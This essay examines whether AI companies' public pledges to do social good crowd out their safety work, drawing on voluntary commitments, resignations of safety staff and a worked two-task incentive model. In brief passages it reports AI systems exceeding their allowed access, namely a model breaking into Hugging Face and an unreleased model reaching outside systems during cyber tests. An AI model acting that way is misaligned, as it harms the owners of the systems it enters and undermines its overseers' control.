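# Do beneficial-use pledges trade off against safety obligations inside AI companies?

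## What companies promise about benefit and about safety

AI companies make two kinds of promise to the public. A beneficial-use pledge is a commitment to develop or deploy AI for a stated social good, such as medicine, science, education or cyber defence. A safety obligation is a duty to test for, limit or report harm from AI, which a company may take on voluntarily or a law may impose. Both can draw on the same staff, computers and time, so people disagree about whether the pledges detract from the obligations.

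In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments that cover both safety and benefit. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document, starts with safety tests and ends with a commitment to use AI to help address problems such as cancer and climate change.

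The first commitment is to red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its flaws. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives much the same definition. The companies promise that both their own staff and outsiders will run these tests for every major public release of a new model within scope. The tests must cover bias, hacking, control of physical equipment, a model's capacity to copy itself, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The eighth commitment is to support frontier systems that can help with "society's greatest challenges". Its examples are climate change, the early detection of cancer, and cyber threats, and it also covers training for students and workers. The six commitments in between cover sharing information about risks,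 guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated pictures and sound, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, and researching harm to society.

Eight more companies signed the voluntary White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Donald Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

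A frontier model is a general-purpose model at the limit of what the industry can currently build. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the July text explicitly targeted models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant stronger than GPT-4 or Claude 2. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to models stronger than the company's own best. A company that lagged behind its rivals could therefore release its strongest model yet without having to red-team it under the July wording, but not under the September wording. Drafters of a safety commitment have to take care over a threshold like this. The eighth commitment didn't need one because it isn't tied to any particular release.

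The two promises also overlap. According to the red-teaming passage on hacking, hacking capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and may belong in a system. A model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities therefore counts as both a danger under the first commitment and a benefit under the eighth, and someone inside the company has to decide how much of it to release.

### Four kinds of benefit pledge

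Benefit pledges differ a good deal in how much they commit anyone to do.

- Mission statements give a direction and little else. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company OpenAI, has this one: "Our mission is to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." There is no sum in it, no date and no project.
- Signed commitments have a counterparty, usually a government. The eighth White House commitment is still a live example, since the signatories intended the whole list to stand until regulations on the same issues replaced it.
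- Philanthropic funds give money away. The OpenAI Foundation runs a programme on life sciences and curing diseases, and in September 2026 it published news of work on public health data and on forecasts for smallholder farmers.
- Product programmes put a company's own systems to work on health, science or cyber defence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose predictions biologists can look up free of charge, is probably the best known.

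These categories overlap. A fund can pay for safety as well as for benefit. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has a programme on life sciences and another on "AI resilience", which supports technical work on both the benefits and the risks of AI. A product programme can also earn money.

### Voluntary, contractual and legal obligations

Most of what AI companies owe on safety, they owe because they said so. The White House commitments are voluntary. So are most safety frameworks, the published policies in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them; Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. (A law can still require a company to have such a policy, or to follow it.)

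The latest voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). On benefit, the signatories promised steps "to build a positive future" (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives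 promise to 'self-police' AI development*).

Companies owe contractual obligations to particular partners. The few public examples are fairly weak. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, that let it examine their models directly for risks. Agreements with customers and cloud providers may contain stricter terms, but outsiders seldom see them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed contracts among the sources of obligation for its security programme, along with industry practice, internal policy, regulations and statutes.

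Legal obligations bind companies whether or not they agree to them. The European Union's AI Act is the main example written for AI, but older laws also apply. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and plaintiffs in a California class action now accuse OpenAI of violating a state computer fraud law, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

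A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in 2023 that a company that breaks a public commitment may face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which polices deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In principle this applies to benefit pledges too, but it is hard to see how a company could break a promise to "help address" society's greatest challenges unless it did nothing at all.

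### Why the two promises are hard to compare

A benefit pledge is usually open-ended. It has no deadline, a company can fulfill it to any degree, and doing so produces visible results, such as a grant, a database or a drug candidate. A safety obligation is usually a condition on release that the company either meets or does not. If it has not run the tests or a safeguard is missing, the company is supposed to delay the model's release. When the obligation works, it prevents an attack or a failure, which gives the company no visible result to announce.

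Companies therefore get credit more easily for benefit programmes than for safety work. Even a modest benefit programme gets noticed at its first result, whereas safety work tends to become news when it fails, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. Secrecy adds to this imbalance, because companies have decent reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights, and sometimes the rules themselves are not public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported on government rules for frontier models after a White House meeting with the leading companies that August. Outsiders who compare the two promises will see more of the benefit side, which may not reflect where the effort goes.

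These tendencies have exceptions. A fund with a stated sum and deadline is a precise benefit pledge. The seventh White House commitment is a very vague safety obligation, in which companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, to privacy and to protecting children. Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories on their public record, had so much trouble deciding what would satisfy such wording that they questioned whether it means anything.

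### What counts as a trade-off

A benefit pledge trades off against safety when giving the pledge more weight leads a company to do less safety work, or make a weaker safety decision, than it otherwise would have. The comparison holds everything else fixed, including rivals, investors, laws and the state of the technology.

A rise or fall in safety staff after a pledge doesn't show whether the pledge helped or hurt safety, because the number might have changed anyway. Suppose a company has 100 people on safety, makes a large pledge to medicine, and has 120 a year later. If it would have had 140 without the pledge, the pledge reduced its safety staff by 20. Now suppose the number falls from 100 to 80, but competition would have pushed it down to 70 without the pledge. In that case, the pledge left the company with 10 more safety staff than it would otherwise have had.

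A trade-off could turn up in four places, and they call for different evidence.

Benefit pledges and safety obligations most obviously conflict over budgets. An hour of a chip's or an engineer's time spent on a protein model cannot also go to a safety test. But the two compete only if they draw on the same resources. A donor's money that could go only to medical research takes nothing from the safety team, and a benefit programme that brings in new funds might even increase what is available for both.

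Pledges about benefit and safety can also conflict over release dates. Safety tests take time, and a promise to help patients or defend hospitals from hackers gives a company a reason to finish them sooner. Even a company with a generous safety budget could allow too little time for testing.

Decision rules set who may stop a release and what they may consider, which can include benefits. In the same October 2024 notes, Anthropic planned tiered access in which a partner could get adjusted safeguards after vetting. Anthropic would vet two things, one of which was how beneficial the partner's use was. That may be sensible, since a vaccine laboratory has questions that a general chatbot should refuse. But it also lets the company loosen a safeguard for a good purpose, and whether this leads to a weaker decision depends on how well the vetting works.

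The fourth place is scrutiny by the public and by a company's own staff and board. A firm with a reputation for good works may face easier questions. After the September 2026 meeting, Trump told reporters that he believed frontier models would be "used for the good", and that the government would catch the cases where they were not. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Optimism and light oversight went together that day, but it is much less clear whether the optimism caused the light oversight, since Trump had opposed new AI rules anyway.

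### The missing counterfactual

In every one of these places, it is hard to tell whether a company that promises great benefits and then handles safety badly does so because of the promise. OpenAI comes close to being such a company. Its foundation exists to benefit all of humanity. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing. The report gives no grounds for attributing the haste to the mission. That would require knowing what OpenAI would have done with the same rivals and investors but no mission, and it might well have hurried just as much.

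Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have acted if it had made different pledges. Researchers can compare companies that promise a lot with companies that promise little, but the ones that promise a lot are also bigger and closer to the frontier. Researchers can also follow one company over time, but competition changes along with the pledges. What executives said when they made a decision is more direct evidence, though people give respectable reasons for things they wanted to do anyway.

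Even when companies do what they pledged, the pledge may not be the reason. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments publish reports on what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capability reports help sell models. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the six signatories of the 2026 accord had already adopted several of its practices. A promise to do what a company already does has no measurable effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some months after signing, partly to show whether signing changed what they did. Such reports would also help in assessing benefit pledges, although they would still rely on each company's own account of what it would have done without the pledge.

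Competition and revenue are the main rival explanations for weak safety work. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions by frontier developers. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and the most vocal of the executives in favor of slowing down, spoke after the White House meeting of winning the AI race and winning it safely. Revenue adds to the pressure to release quickly, because a finished model earns nothing from customers while it waits for tests, whether or not the company has charitable aims.

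Companies' behaviour offers a rough way to tell these explanations apart. If competition and revenue are weakening safety, we would expect companies to rush a coding assistant or an image generator as readily as a medical tool. If benefit pledges are weakening it, we would expect companies to rush mainly the projects the pledges cover, or to cite the benefits whenever a safety decision is close. Even this test is less clear for product programmes, because a health product can serve both the pledge and the sales target.

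People tend to take one of four views on whether benefit pledges trade off against safety. Some believe that the pledges take time, money, staff and attention away from safety work. Others believe that benefit and safety support each other, since a system has to be reliable before it can do much good; Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the 2026 meeting that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". A third group accepts that moving faster may reduce safety somewhat, but argues that delay also harms the people an earlier release would have helped. A fourth group doubts that pledges change much in either direction, because companies would have made the same decisions without them.

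## The case that benefit pledges crowd out safety work

Crowding out happens when one activity displaces another that needs the same time, money, staff or attention. Critics who see it inside AI companies can accept that the companies sincerely want to cure diseases. They think a company can only attend to so much at once, and that the work it has promised to the public takes priority over safety work that few people would notice.

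Former safety staff have made the complaint most forcefully. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He also said his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had publicly pledged the team 20 percent of the company's computing resources. The law professor Peter Salib, who quotes that remark in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), concluded that the company had probably abandoned public safety for profit.

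David Robinson made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2026. He had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Express Tribune in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had quit Anthropic a month earlier, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the industry can't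 be trusted to regulate itself.

Leike wrote about products, Robinson about launches and Coxon about a race. None of them specifically blamed a beneficial-use pledge, so the case against pledges combines their testimony with economics.

### From a public promise to a neglected test

The argument starts with how visible a pledge is. Once a company has promised to help cure cancer, journalists and investors know to ask about its progress, and staff know their leaders would like to announce some.

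Progress towards such a target is also easy to measure. A manager can report the number of launches, users, partner hospitals or published protein structures every month, and everyone will understand the figures.

Safety is much harder to count because successful safety work leaves little to see, and existing measures can mislead. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that a model's score on a safety metric may rise along with its general capabilities, in which case researchers have also made the model more intelligent, with mixed effects on safety. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

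*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) formally models this difficulty. An employer hires workers who can each take safety measures or skip them. Skipping them causes a disaster only some of the time, and otherwise the employer sees an ordinary result. The employer can find out who was careless by paying for an inspection or by waiting for a disaster.

The last step is that staff and managers favor work with results they can count. Suppose an engineer has one free week before a medical model launches. She can finish a feature that a partner hospital asked for, or look into an odd result in a safety test. The feature will appear in the launch announcement, while the odd result will probably turn out to be harmless, leaving her with nothing to show for the week. If she and her colleagues keep choosing features, safety work shrinks without anyone having decided to cut it. This fits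 Robinson's account of his own team. He wrote that they were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes.

### A model with two tasks

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the logic of the last step in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They study a "principal", such as an employer, who wants an "agent", such as an employee, to do several things, some of which are easier to measure than others. Their main example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Teachers then have a reason to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

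They use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and annoying. The homeowner can measure the completion date but not the builder's attention to detail, and a builder chasing the bonus would skimp on the detail. A launch date can similarly lead a safety team to skimp on work that is hard to measure.

A stripped-down version of their model has an agent who divides effort between benefit work, *b*, and safety work, *s*. The agent might be a manager or a whole company. Each unit of benefit work brings a reward α and each unit of safety work a reward β. These rewards can include praise, promotion and the agent's own satisfaction as well as money, so β can be well above zero even if nobody pays for safety. The agent's effort has a cost:

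cost = ½*b*² + ½*s*² + γ*bs*

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring or expensive than the one before. The final term captures how the two tasks affect each other. If γ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, for example because both need the same engineers and chips. Economists call such tasks substitutes. If γ is negative, work on one makes the other easier, and the tasks are complements. (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines the terms in the same way, by whether effort on one task raises or lowers the marginal cost of the other.)

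The agent chooses *b* and *s* to make α*b* + β*s* minus the cost as large as possible. That means adding effort to each task until the reward for a little more of it equals the cost of a little more:

α = *b* + γ*s*

β = *s* + γ*b*

The first equation gives *b* = α − γ*s*. Putting this into the second gives β = *s* + γα − γ²*s*, and therefore

*s* = (β − γα) / (1 − γ²)

By the same steps, *b* = (α − γβ) / (1 − γ²). Both formulas hold for γ between −1 and 1, as long as neither effort falls to zero.

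In the table below, the reward for safety stays at β = 1 while the reward for benefit work rises from 1 to 1.5, as it might under a prominent pledge.

| γ | Reward for benefit, α | Benefit effort, *b* | Safety effort, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
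| −0.5 (complements) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

With γ = 0.5, safety effort halves, from 0.67 to 0.33, although the reward for safety hasn't changed. With γ = −0.5, the same increase in α raises safety effort from 2.0 to 2.33. If γ were 0.5 and α rose to 2, safety work would stop altogether. These magnitudes are arbitrary, but whether safety effort rises or falls depends only on the sign of γ. People who think that pledges crowd out safety are in effect claiming that γ is positive, while people who think that benefit and safety support each other are claiming that it's negative.

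Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume an extreme kind of substitution, in which the burden on the agent depends only on total effort. That corresponds to γ = 1 here, and if the tasks are rewarded unequally, the agent puts all the effort into the better-rewarded one.

The model also weakens a common reply to the critics, that a safe system does more good. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's costs, and that interactions in their value to the principal don't affect it in the same way. A hospital may get far more from an AI system that is both capable and safe, but an engineer will still neglect safety if her rewards depend only on capability. The reply is stronger if unsafe products lose customers, because rewarding benefit work then partly rewards safety too.

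### What the model implies for a company that wants both

A company could offset the effect of its pledge by rewarding safety more. In the example with γ = 0.5 and α = 1.5, raising β from 1 to 1.25 brings safety effort back to 0.67. Robinson proposes something similar, with "stronger incentives for safety" coming from outside the company.

But rewarding safety requires a way to measure it. In the full 1991 model, tying pay to a noisy measure exposes the agent to luck, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. The noisier the measure, the weaker the reward worth offering. If the principal can't measure a task at all, and the tasks are substitutes, the only way to get more effort on it is to weaken the reward for the other task. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likewise concludes that it may be better to reward the measurable task less strongly than one could.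 An AI company applying this lesson would tone down its pledges, or at least not tie promotions to them.

Another remedy, which Holmstrom and Milgrom favor, is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Their finding supports having a dedicated safety team. OpenAI did the opposite in 2024, when it dissolved Superalignment and said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its research groups. *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reports critics' reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

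The model only partly supports those critics. A researcher who works solely on safety no longer has to choose between two tasks, but whoever allocates the company's computing power still has to choose between them. Leike's team was separate from the product teams, and he still complained that it couldn't get enough computing power.

### Urgency

A pledge may also weaken safety by making delay seem harmful. Suppose a company believes that its next model will lead to a drug that saves a million lives a year. A week of extra testing then seems to mean about 19,000 more deaths, and a safety team that wants the week has to justify that loss by pointing to a harm that may never happen. Without the promised drug, the same week would cost the company only revenue. In the model, this urgency reduces β because every hour of testing now carries a penalty.

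Companies do attach dates to promises like these. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told investors ahead of the company's stock market listing that AI could cure cancer within a decade, as Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). Doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that timeline impossible. If they're right, a company that took the date seriously would give up testing time to save lives that an earlier release couldn't save. Even if the date is right, delaying a model by a week needn't delay a cure by a week, because clinical trials take years.

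It's less clear that such promises have made anyone hurry. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Amodei had called for the industry to slow down before he made that prediction, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed him. Evidently an executive can believe that a cure is near and still ask for more time, at least when rivals would have to wait as well.

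### Moral standing

Pledges might also make it harder for staff to object. Someone who wants to delay a video app just seems careful, whereas someone who wants to delay a cancer tool can seem indifferent to patients. She may have exactly the same evidence in both cases, but with the cancer tool she also has to defend her motives, and some people in her position will keep quiet. (Moral licensing, in which people allow themselves worse conduct after doing something good, is a separate mechanism that requires no doubter.)

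Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, have described something similar in how companies deal with the public. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called technology companies' justification for moving into military work "simply a cover" for concentrating power and funding. According to the institute, companies that present themselves as defenders of a civilisation can dismiss calls for accountability as harmful to the national interest. Khlaaf was talking about defence, but a promise to cure diseases could protect a company from such calls in the same way.

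Evidence from inside the companies is thin. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). He didn't specify why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur noted in *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, so his letter doesn't show that a good cause created the pressure. Coxon's description of Anthropic links pressure to a good cause more directly. He said that the staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. On this account, their confidence in the company's good intentions is a reason to hurry. But their cause is building AI more safely than anyone else, which is different from a pledge to medicine or science.

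Some of what happened next counts against the mechanism. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Any pressure that Anthropic's mission puts on doubters didn't stop these two from speaking. They may be unusually secure, though, and a junior engineer who wants another week of tests might feel less free to speak.

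### Would money have the same effect without a pledge?

The main objection to this argument is that commercial reward would displace safety work even without benefit pledges. Launches and users are easy to count, and they bring in revenue. Most of the witnesses make this point. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI when it introduced advertisements in ChatGPT, warned of the "economic engine" the company was building, according to Tech Brew. Fortune (2025) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the competition to build human-level AI "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

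There is more money at stake now than there was then. In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

To state the objection precisely in the two-task model, we can split the reward for benefit work into a commercial part *m* and a part *p* that comes from the pledge, so that α = *m* + *p*. Safety effort depends only on the total. If γ = 0.5 and β = 1, a company with *m* = 1 and *p* = 0.5 does 0.33 units of safety work, and so does a company with *m* = 1.5 and no pledge. An observer couldn't tell from the amount of safety work alone which company had made the pledge.

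The two parts also overlap in practice. Amodei made his cancer prediction to people who might buy Anthropic's shares, so it may have raised the commercial reward as well as public expectations.

Defenders of the crowding-out view can point out that some pledged projects, such as free scientific databases, earn little or nothing directly, so commercial reward is a weaker explanation for any engineers and chips they take from safety. The moral standing a pledge gives a project is also harder to explain by profit alone. Hitzig could use a newspaper article to criticize advertising without seeming to oppose anything noble, but an employee who wants to hold back a medical tool doesn't have that advantage. These are reasons to expect a pledge to add to commercial pressure, but they don't show how much. For now, the commercial explanation has better support because people who worked at the companies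 name commercial pressure directly and don't name the pledges.

OpenAI denies that it must sacrifice safety to deliver benefits. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they believed both in "delivering on the tremendous upside" and in reducing serious risks, and that the company was willing to delay releases. In the week that Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its safety tests, which contradicts the crude version of the critics' view, that safety always gives way. The decision is compatible with the two-task model, since a test with a pass mark is one of the few parts of safety that a manager can easily count. Robinson's complaint was mostly about culture and careful planning, which can't be tested this way.

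### Evidence that would separate pledges from profit

Checking which projects a company rushes would be most useful for a pledged project that earns nothing, such as a free tool for researchers who study rare diseases. The company would have little financial reason to rush such a tool, so if it did, the pledge would be a more likely cause. Anyone checking would have to compare the tests the tool received with the tests it needed, because a low-risk tool may reasonably need fewer.

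Researchers could also use the timing of a pledge that a company made for reasons unrelated to its market, perhaps because a government invited it to. They could compare how the company's hours spent on safety changed after the pledge with how they changed over the same period at a similar company that received no invitation.

Internal records would be more direct evidence. Pay and promotion criteria would show whether a pledge changes anybody's rewards. If it doesn't, *p* is close to zero and the two-task argument doesn't apply to it. Minutes and messages from release decisions would show what happened when someone asked for more time, and whether the answer was about revenue or patients. Companies rarely publish such documents, but a court might order them to hand some over. In November 2026, several nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop the development of advanced systems (Public Citizen,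 *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). Their case is about bioweapons and cyberattacks, so any evidence it produced on benefit pledges would be incidental.

All of these tests assume that benefit work and safety work compete. If a company's safety effort reliably rose whenever the reward for benefit work went up and the reward for safety stayed the same, γ would be negative, and neither the pledge nor the profit motive would be crowding out safety work.

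## The case that benefit and safety work support each other

AI company leaders are the people who most often say that benefit and safety go together. Speaking for OpenAI as its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety "is what allows progress to go further and benefit more people". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", which makes safety work part of benefit work. But both can still need the same engineer at the same time, so the definition does little to settle whether they trade off in practice.

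The executives don't claim that benefit and safety work always support each other. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work. Lehane accepts that if companies can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first. The executives think benefit work helps safety more often than it hurts it, which would make γ negative in the two-task model. They have several reasons, some much better than others.

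### Customers who pay for reliability

A company that has promised to help medicine will probably sell to hospitals and drug makers. These customers can't use a system that invents facts or leaks records, so the company earns more by making it safer. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that Amodei found "synergies" between safety research and products for business, because "businesses value trust and reliability". He contrasts this with consumer companies that depend on advertising and so have a reason to make their products addictive.

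This works only if buyers can recognise a safer system and are willing to pay for it, and if the safety work that protects them also protects everyone else.

There is some evidence that buyers care about safety. A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt that Anthropic's model, Claude, was more secure. But Kahn also concluded that businesses choose Claude largely because it is better at the tasks they need done. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code. The drug maker Novo Nordisk wanted to spend less time on paperwork, and a system built around Claude now compiles its clinical trial reports in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks. In a 2026 survey of 820 decision makers, the leading measures of success for AI were productivity (55 percent) and lower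 costs (51 percent), according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. Safety could still matter to these buyers, since a bank, for example, may rule out unreliable models before comparing the rest on price.

The claim that what protects the customer also protects everyone else is more doubtful. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's operation in the Americas, described what customers want with the question "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A model that always does what its user asks is ideal for an accountant, but it would also help someone planning an attack.

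Customers mostly pay to avoid harms that fall on them. A hospital will notice a wrong dose or a leaked record, but it has no way of noticing whether the same model would help a stranger grow a pathogen, and little financial reason to care. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and markets tend to supply too little protection against it.

Insurance might correct this by charging careless companies more, but only for harms that insurers can cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic said little there about the risks to people other than investors.

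Customers do pay for some protections that also benefit others. No bank wants its chatbot to give out instructions for a bioweapon, and Kahn lists resistance to such requests among Claude's selling points. But this demand is for protection against misuse that could embarrass the customer. A bank has much less reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers.

### Learning from gradual release

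OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what goes wrong, and then releases a somewhat stronger one. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes that worry as misplaced but says it led the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that is weak evidence that far more capable models will be too.

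The argument assumes that AI progresses gradually. If dangerous abilities arrived in one jump, experience with weak models would teach developers little about strong ones. OpenAI believes that these abilities grow gradually, so developers can use each model's problems to anticipate the next one's, and on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A company that keeps a benefit pledge by releasing a model to the public would then also learn safety lessons from the release.

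Some of those lessons would be hard to learn any other way. According to Kahn, Anthropic's threat intelligence team caught Chinese hackers using Claude to penetrate infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get IT jobs at American companies. A tester could have guessed that a model might write a convincing job application, but probably not who would use it for fraud or how.

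But Anthropic could catch these misuses only because they had already started, and people outside the company bear the harm while it learns. The harm from a fraudulent job application is tolerable, and the fix protects many later employers. After an engineered pandemic, fixing the model would come too late. The argument holds only for harms that people can recover from, so it weakens as models become able to do more lasting damage.

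OpenAI partly concedes this. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" and says that a model's risks may one day become unacceptable "even relative to benefits". It might then test the model in controlled settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed without releasing the model itself.

The lessons also have to arrive in time. In a February 2026 review of its safety framework, Anthropic said it had supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

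A company can also learn a lot without releasing anything. In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter controls after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, and it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). To show that wide release helps safety, OpenAI would have to identify lessons from public use that its own testers or a small group of trusted users couldn't have taught it.

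### Paying for a place at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too much about commercial products, but their own company also sells them. They explain this by saying that safety researchers need the most powerful models, because new dangers appear there first, and that rivals and governments listen to the companies that build those models. OpenAI similarly held early on that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

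Staying at the frontier is expensive, and useful products pay for the data and computing power it requires. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* recounts that Amodei helped discover the scaling laws, the finding that models improve with more data and computing power. In September 2026 he described Anthropic's course as a "middle way" between withholding AI's benefits and building it recklessly fast, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

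In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach describes the theory behind what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which a frontier company publishes its safety practices, hires the best safety researchers and speaks credibly to lawmakers, and its rivals copy whatever works.

Anthropic's February review gives some evidence that being at the frontier helps a company influence others on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built similar filters against bioweapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own influence, though, and the others might have done the same anyway. Anthropic also admits in the review that the US government has moved slowly and that the strictest safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has likewise argued that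 laboratories alone can't address the risks, Outlook Business reported. A company at the frontier seems to influence its rivals' policies more easily than it can get governments to act.

The frontier argument can justify almost any release, so it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a particular model. A company can argue that releasing the best model in the world keeps it at the frontier, and that releasing the second-best brings in the revenue it needs to catch up. It can cite reckless rivals as a reason to stay ahead, and careful rivals as a sign that the race to the top is working.

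Its supporters should therefore be able to say what would count against it. They could name a level of danger at which their company would give up its lead even if nobody followed. Amodei came fairly close when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and to resist business and political pressure. A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from a close reading of the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. He also noted the company's claim that it would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The two accounts lead to different predictions about what Anthropic will do the next time a rival is ahead and a test result is worrying.

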